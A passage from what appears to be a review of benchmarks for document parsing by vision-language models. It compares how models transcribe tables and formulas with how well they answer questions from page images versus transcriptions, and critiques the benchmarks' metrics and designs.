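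Results on cropped tables suggest that Infinity-Parser improved more at finding and formatting tables than at reading them, at least in English. In English, its score on cropped tables from OmniDocBench fell from 87 to 85, even though its full-page score rose by 10 points. Its score on Chinese cropped tables rose from 81 to 87. It also gained 8 points on PubTabNet, which has tables from scientific articles, and 14 on FinTabNet, which has tables from annual reports. Its training data included academic papers and financial reports, so it may have learned the conventions of such tables.

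A separate experiment on 22,000 documents compared reinforcement learning with ordinary training, using the average edit distance over text, formulas, tables and reading order, where lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.346. Ordinary training worsened this to 0.375, while reinforcement learning with all three rewards improved it to 0.260. This is good evidence for the training method, but the evidence for each separate reward is weaker. Adding the reward for paragraph count improved the result by 0.007 and adding the one for order improved it by another 0.020, but changing only the number of training documents moved the result up and down by as much as 0.064.

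### Youtu-Parsing-Omni and its predecessor

On OmniDocBench 1.6, Youtu-Parsing-Omni outscores its predecessor, Youtu-Parsing, by 4.8 points on tables, 3.2 on formulas and 1.7 on text. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the new model is better at organising content as well as recognising it.

The comparison can't establish a cause, because the two models differ in many ways. Youtu-Parsing-Omni has 5 billion parameters instead of 2.5 billion, and it writes the page in one pass, whereas the older model decodes regions in parallel. It also has a new encoder for images, audio and video, and went through the two extra training stages described above. On PureDocBench, scores rose by 5 to 7 points for text, 7 to 9 for tables and 9 to 11 for formulas, depending on the condition of the page. Structured content still gained more than text, but by a smaller proportion.

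### Misread symbols and misplaced ones

A model can misread a number, writing 185 for 135, or put the correct number in the wrong column. Comparing TEDS, which scores both cell text and table structure, with TEDS-S, which scores only structure, roughly separates these errors. The table shows how many points several models lose on OmniDocBench 1.6, and how many of those they still lose when only structure is scored.

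| Model | Points lost on TEDS | Points lost on TEDS-S | Grid's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 16.9 | 13.3 | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 71% |
| MinerU2.5 | 12.1 | 8.5 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.9 | 7.0 | 65% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 6.6 | 4.1 | 62% |
| Youtu-Parsing-Omni | 3.2 | 1.8 | 56% |

Most of the lost points come from errors in the grid, although the share is smaller for the better parsers. The resolution experiment fits this pattern, since PaddleOCR-VL gained 2.6 points on tables and 1.9 of them also appear in TEDS-S. Poor resolution evidently makes a model misread rows, cells and spans as well as digits.

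Shares of lost points don't give the number of errors, because some errors lower the score more than others. In the example table, misreading 135 lowers the score by 2.2 points and omitting a row lowers it by 26.7. If every grid error in MinerU2.5-Pro's output were a missing row like this and every text error a single wrong digit, the model would misread about seven numbers for each row it lost. A table that the model fails to find also counts as a grid error, and swapped headings count as a text error even though the mistake is in where the model put the words. *CoReTab*'s analysis of wrong answers did count errors, but its largest group, wrong cell contents, could include both misreading the right cell and copying from another one.

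Reading text and working out where it belongs may also depend on different abilities. Shen and colleagues gave two encoders the same training on general images, but started one with weights from a language model and the other with random weights. The encoder that started from a language model scored 767 out of 1,000 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, while the other scored 636. On BLINK, which tests spatial and relational perception, the encoder that started from a language model scored lower, at 43 against 53. Neither test involved document parsing, so the link to misplaced table cells is only plausible.

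For formulas, the CDM program already does most of what is needed to count symbol errors and position errors separately, because it checks the two in separate steps. Benchmarks could publish both counts with almost no extra work, although Horn and Keuper's examples of formulas that get perfect scores despite misplaced superscripts suggest that the position check would need to be stricter first.

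## Whether a correct transcription shows understanding

Transcription scores measure whether a model copies a table's contents and recovers its relations, the first two senses of "understand". Researchers can test whether these scores also predict the third sense, using the relations to answer questions, by asking a model the same questions under three conditions. The model gets the page image, a transcription made from the image by a model or parser, or a correct transcription.

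Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly from the image, 55% from its own transcription and 75% from the correct transcription. Reading errors can't explain the 25% it misses with the correct transcription. Parsing errors account for the 20-point gap between the two transcriptions. The model does better from the image than from its own transcription, so the transcription must have lost something the model could use from the image. Most studies compare only two of these three conditions.

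### The same table as an image and as text

*TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared images with correct transcriptions. The researchers took 700 questions about 629 tables from five existing question sets, wrote each table in HTML, Markdown and LaTeX, and rendered an image from each version. Their strict score requires the exact answer, and their lenient score also accepts a longer reply that contains it. The table gives average percentages over the three formats.

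| Model | Strict: image | Strict: text | Lenient: image | Lenient: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65 | 65 | 72 | 72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 58 | 62 | 66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50 | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48 | 46 | 53 | 55 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 42 | 37 | 53 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39 | 49 | 43 | 54 |

Gemini did equally well with images and text, while Gemma scored at least 10 points higher with text. InternVL seemed to do better with images under strict scoring, but lenient scoring reversed this, so the apparent advantage came from its wordier answers to text. Ministral did better with images on both scores.

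Even with a correct transcription, every model missed between 28% and 52% of the questions by the lenient score. Questions that required counting, arithmetic or several answers were the hardest. The prompt allowed only the answer, with no working, so the models' scores on calculations could be higher in normal use.

Half of the 700 questions are labeled "hard" because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash together answered them correctly in at most three of six attempts from images. For these two models, the sharp drop in accuracy on hard questions therefore partly follows from how the questions were chosen. This calls for caution in taking the drop as a sign that multi-step reasoning is still difficult, as the researchers do.

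The images were also clean, which may explain why text helped Gemini and GPT-5.2 so little here. By contrast, reading failures caused most errors on the web images of WildTableBench. *TABLET* (2025), a dataset of two million tables, most with their original appearance, criticises earlier datasets for rendering images from markup, which loses visual details. A survey, *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that table images are generally harder than table text.

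A model can also get the same score on images and text while answering different questions correctly. *Does Table Source Matter?* (2025) tested small open models on scientific tables in both forms. Qwen2-VL-7B answered 39% of the questions correctly from images and 22% from text, with a "consistency" of 60%. If consistency counts questions that the model got right both times or wrong both times, it answered only about 11% correctly in both forms, and got half of the questions it answered correctly from text wrong from the image.

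### Copying without answering, and answering without copying

Ahsan and colleagues also had the models transcribe the tables from images, and scored the results with GriTS. On images rendered from HTML, Qwen3-VL-8B copied the cell contents almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 in both HTML and Markdown, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.94 in Markdown. Yet Qwen answered only 50% of the questions correctly from images, compared with 65% for Gemini. A correct transcription raised Qwen's score by only 3 points.

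Gemma 3 12B scored about 0.8 on copying cell contents and gained 10 points when it received the table as text, which suggests that reading errors caused many of its wrong answers.

Gemini answered questions well but scored 0.05 on writing the same images out as HTML, because only 6% of its HTML outputs contained a table that a program could read. Its Markdown was nearly perfect, so the failure concerned the output format. The prompt asked for code that exactly represented the image, and Gemini may have written long styling instructions and reached the output limit, although the researchers don't give a cause.

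*DISCO* (Benkirane, Goldwater and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models can use content they don't transcribe. The researchers had GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer questions directly from the page. They also had each model transcribe the page first, and a language model then answered from the transcription. They tried text from specialised OCR systems too. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained the correct answer.

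| Documents | Direct from image | VLM transcription | OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-page forms and letters | 88 | 85 | 84 |
| Infographics | 78 | 64 | 74 |
| Multi-page documents | 50 | 49 | 52 |

Each set has fewer than 500 questions, so gaps of two or three points mean little, but the 14-point loss on infographics is much larger. Benkirane and colleagues suggest that turning a layout into a line of text discards spatial cues. This can't be the whole explanation, because the OCR text is also linear and lost only 4 points. The VLMs probably also left out or reworded some text when transcribing.

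Benchmarks that score parsing and question answering side by side also show that the two abilities come apart. Fu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *OCRBench v2*, tested models on eight abilities with 10,000 public questions and 1,500 private images. "Parsing" covers tables, charts, formulas and whole documents, "understanding" mostly asks for information visible in the image, and "reasoning" needs inference or outside knowledge. These are English scores out of 100 for four of the models:

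| Model | Public: parsing | Public: understanding | Public: reasoning | Private: parsing | Private: understanding | Private: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 71 | 56 | 23 | 74 | 62 |
| InternVL3-14B | 38 | 79 | 61 | 21 | 72 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 73 | 56 | 13 | 79 | 46 |
| Monkey | 16 | 60 | 42 | 26 | 61 | 22 |

On the private images, Monkey, an early open model, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on parsing but 40 points lower on reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored half as high as Monkey on parsing and twice as high on reasoning.

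The table doesn't show that parsing is harder than understanding. Fu and colleagues score parsing with TEDS, which gives low marks to output in an unexpected format, but they give a short answer full marks if the correct one appears anywhere in the reply. Gemini 3 Pro scores 27 for parsing and 78 for understanding on the March 2026 leaderboard on the project's website, *ocrbench v2*. The same model scores 89 on tables in OmniDocBench 1.6, so its low parsing score probably comes from the required formats, or from the charts and other tasks in the average.

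*CC-OCR v2* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on parsing and question answering, among other tasks. Kimi K2.5 came first on both, with 68 and 89, and Step3-VL-10B came last on both, with 29 and 75. GPT-5.5 scored 64 on parsing, but only 4 points more than Step3-VL-10B on question answering. Across the models, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.59, so better parsers tend to answer better, with many exceptions. Seed 2.0 Pro ranked third on parsing and twelfth on question answering, and Qwen3.5-9B ranked thirteenth and sixth. However, the two tasks use different documents, so the results don't show that any model answered questions about a page it could not transcribe.

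### Probes of structure

A probe is a question about the table's structure alone, such as how many columns it has or what a given position contains. Ahsan and colleagues ran ten probes on their tables. The table here gives the results for seven of them on images, as percentages averaged over the three formats.

| Probe | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the columns | 98 | 98 | 89 |
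| Name the column at a given index | 95 | 96 | 90 |
| Give the first cell below the headers | 95 | 96 | 91 |
| Count the rows | 85 | 3 | 31 |
| Give the value at a given position | 19 | 15 | 30 |
| Give the position of a value | 3 | 1 | 29 |
| List a given row | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Differences in how people number rows explain most of the low scores in the last rows better than the gap the researchers describe between recognising a table's structure and navigating it. Gemini counts columns almost perfectly but almost never counts rows correctly, which is unlikely to reflect a real difference in ability. The prompt for counting rows doesn't specify whether to include the header, and a model that always includes it will be wrong by one every time.

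The position probes have a similar problem. Their prompt numbers rows and columns from zero, starting at the top left. In a simplified revenue table with one header row, the top-left cell is "Year", so the 95 for 2024 is in row 1, column 2. If the answer key instead starts numbering rows at the first row of data, the expected answer is row 0, column 2.

Two further results support this explanation. When a probe asked for the number of rows and columns together, Gemini got both right in 0.1% of cases but earned about half of the partial credit, as a model would if it got every column count right and every row count wrong. When the researchers removed the instructions on numbering, GPT-5.2's score for giving the value at a position rose from 19 to 71.

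Both leading models listed a row correctly at most 5% of the time with either prompt. The probe requires every cell to match exactly, and the researchers don't establish why the models fail. An inability to read rows is unlikely to be the cause, because GPT-5.2 scored at least 0.94 on cell contents when it transcribed the same full tables in HTML or Markdown.

Better probes would refer to the table's contents instead of row numbers. For the example table of regional revenues, the questions could be which headings are above 95, which figure is directly below 120, and which year is in the same row as 102. Each question has one answer however the rows are numbered. The first also tests whether the model links 95 to both "South" and "Revenue", which TABVERSE's column probes do not test.

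### Tracing failures to their sources

Peng and colleagues designed CC-OCR v2 to identify why models fail on real documents. Its 7,093 samples cover text recognition, parsing, locating content on the page, extracting fields and answering questions. Annotators labelled each sample for ten properties, including image quality, lighting, layout, language and whether it contains stamps or misleading marks.

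The paper lists 13 types of failure. Three concern the structure of tables and formulas:

- **Schema-axis inversion.** The model reads the values correctly but assigns them to the wrong row or column headers.
- **Superscript flattening.** The model writes an exponent on the main line, so that $b^2$ becomes $b2$.
- **Merged-cell errors.** The model loses row or column spans.

The first type appears in the extraction task, which gives the model a list of named fields to fill in. A field counts only if both its name and its value are right, so the task comes close to testing whether a model can match a value to its header. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 69. Misread characters also count as failures, and the paper doesn't report how often each type of failure occurred, so we can't tell how many of the lost points came from wrong headers.

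Peng and colleagues also examined attention maps, which show the parts of the image that influence the model most as it writes. In one example, the model attended to the relevant part of a table but matched the values to the wrong fields. In another, it attended to the objects it had to count but counted too few. The researchers conclude that finding the right region isn't enough for a correct answer. Their examples are consistent with that, but there are only five, and high attention to a region doesn't show that the model could distinguish the columns there.

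The analysis of document properties is also weaker than described. The paper says it estimates the effect of each property while controlling for the others, but the figures show simple averages for each category. If most curved text is on receipts, for instance, models may score low on curved text because receipts are difficult. The results are most useful for comparing models within a category.

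### How parsing errors affect answers

Many companies use parsers to prepare documents for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions using passages retrieved from a collection. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces OHRBench, a benchmark that measures how parsing errors affect these answers. It has 8,498 questions about 8,561 pages from seven fields, including law, finance and textbooks. GPT-4o wrote the questions from correct transcriptions, and the researchers removed those that a model could answer without the document.

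In one test, two small language models answered questions about text, tables and formulas. They received the right page as either a correct transcription or the output of one of six parsers. The table shows how well the words of their answers matched the correct ones, out of 100. The last column is the parser's edit distance on all content, where lower is better.

| Transcription | Text | Tables | Formulas | Edit distance |
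|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49 | 46 | 34 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (general) | 44 | 42 | 32 | 0.18 |
| InternVL2.5-78B (general) | 42 | 42 | 29 | 0.28 |
| MinerU (multi-stage parser) | 46 | 39 | 29 | 0.24 |
| Marker (multi-stage parser) | 45 | 38 | 28 | 0.28 |
| GOT (end-to-end parser) | 38 | 29 | 24 | 0.27 |
| Nougat (end-to-end parser) | 37 | 23 | 23 | 0.34 |

With Nougat's output, the score fell by half on tables but by only a quarter on text. MinerU, Marker and GOT also lost a larger share on tables and formulas than on text. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, however, lost about 10% on text, 8% on tables and 6% on formulas, so even this early result doesn't show that general models are especially weak on structure.

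Edit distance was a poor predictor of how well the language models answered questions. GOT and Marker had almost the same edit distance, but the language models scored 38 on table questions with Marker's output and 29 with GOT's. The low scores with correct transcriptions are partly due to the two small language models, both from 2024, so these scores don't show how well current models would do.

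Zhang and colleagues then added errors on purpose. Severe recognition errors nearly halved performance for most of the search methods and language models. Differences in formatting, such as extra spaces in formulas or bold type, hardly affected questions about text and lowered scores on tables, formulas and charts by at most 13%. This supports metrics that don't penalize harmless differences in notation. But the choice of table format did affect results. Search worked worse with HTML tables than with Markdown or LaTeX, and the language models gave worse answers from Markdown, which the researchers attribute to Markdown's lack of merged cells.

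The study also confirms that models can answer correctly from a faulty transcription. When the researchers severely damaged the transcriptions, about half of the smaller model's correct answers came from passages with parsing errors.

Later work has looked at avoiding transcription. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025) compares searching OCR text with matching questions directly to page images, on documents of varying quality. It also cites a multilingual study, MultiOCR-QA, in which character errors significantly lowered answer accuracy. DISCO's results suggest that the better approach depends on the document, since working directly from the image was clearly better than using the model's own transcription only on infographics.

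### Reading a formula or writing the familiar one

A language model predicts likely text, so it may write a more common formula instead of the one on the page. Suppose a student's homework contains the quadratic formula with a wrong sign, $b^2+4ac$, and the model transcribes it as $b^2-4ac$. The transcription is wrong even though the formula is now correct, and a teacher who marks it will miss the student's mistake. Because only one symbol differs, CDM and edit similarity would hardly fall.

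One way to test whether a model recalls formulas instead of reading them is to print well-known formulas both in their normal form and with one sign or exponent changed. A model with poor vision would misread plus as minus about as often as minus as plus. If the correct sign is minus, a model that relies on memory would change an incorrect plus to minus much more often than it would change the correct minus to plus. Unfamiliar formulas of similar shape would be a further control, since memory can't help with them.

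In text recognition, Peng and colleagues found that models often invent plausible wording for unclear official seals, and that some drift into unrelated English when they transcribe languages with little training data. Fu and colleagues report that InternVL3-14B read 79% of common kinds of text correctly but only 47% of rare kinds, such as dot-matrix print and partly hidden characters. Rare text is also harder to see, so this gap can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone.

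The same tendency can help with damaged prose. Based on a manual review, Zhang and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-VL-72B coped well with historical and distorted pages because of its strong language model. In a blurred sentence, the likely word is usually the right one. A formula gives much less context for guessing a sign or an exponent, and an unexpected one may be what the reader needs to know.

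Question answering needs a similar check, because a model may remember a fact that it appears to have read. OHRBench removes questions that a model can answer without the document. A benchmark can also change the numbers in the document. If a model still gives the published revenue after the number in the table has been edited, it did not get the answer from the page.

### Two views of what a benchmark should measure

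On one view, a parsing benchmark can require only a faithful transcription. A parser's developers don't know what people will later ask about a page, and each question tests only the few cells it needs. Answers also depend on arithmetic, general knowledge and wording, which are not the parser's job. In OHRBench, some weak answers came from correct transcriptions, so better parsing could not have fixed them. On this view, benchmarks should score whether table values are linked to their headers, count wrong figures and symbols separately, and include tests with altered formulas.

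The other view is that a model shows understanding only by using what it has read, because it can copy a simple table from left to right and top to bottom without connecting any value to its header. Merged headers are harder to copy because the model has to work out how far each one extends, but a correct span still doesn't show that the model can use it. On this view, benchmarks should ask questions that depend on the relations in the table or formula, change the numbers so that models can't answer from memory, and ask each question once with an image and once with text. Formula benchmarks should also require calculation. *From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores 1,022 formula transcriptions separately from 1,328 calculations given as text. But the two sets contain different problems, so the scores can't show whether a model that reads a formula correctly can also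 use it.

The disagreement matters less once the purpose of the system is clear. A system that fills an archive or a database needs to be tested on transcription, because other people and programs will use its output. An assistant that answers questions about a photographed page needs to be tested on understanding, and the correlation of 0.59 in CC-OCR v2 suggests that its transcription score is a poor substitute.

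A single benchmark could serve both purposes by testing all three conditions on the same pages. OmniDocBench already has correct transcriptions, and OHRBench shows how to generate questions from them. Such questions would miss anything the transcription leaves out, such as the colour of a cell, so a benchmark for assistants would also need some questions like those in *TABLET* that require both the table's structure and its visual appearance.
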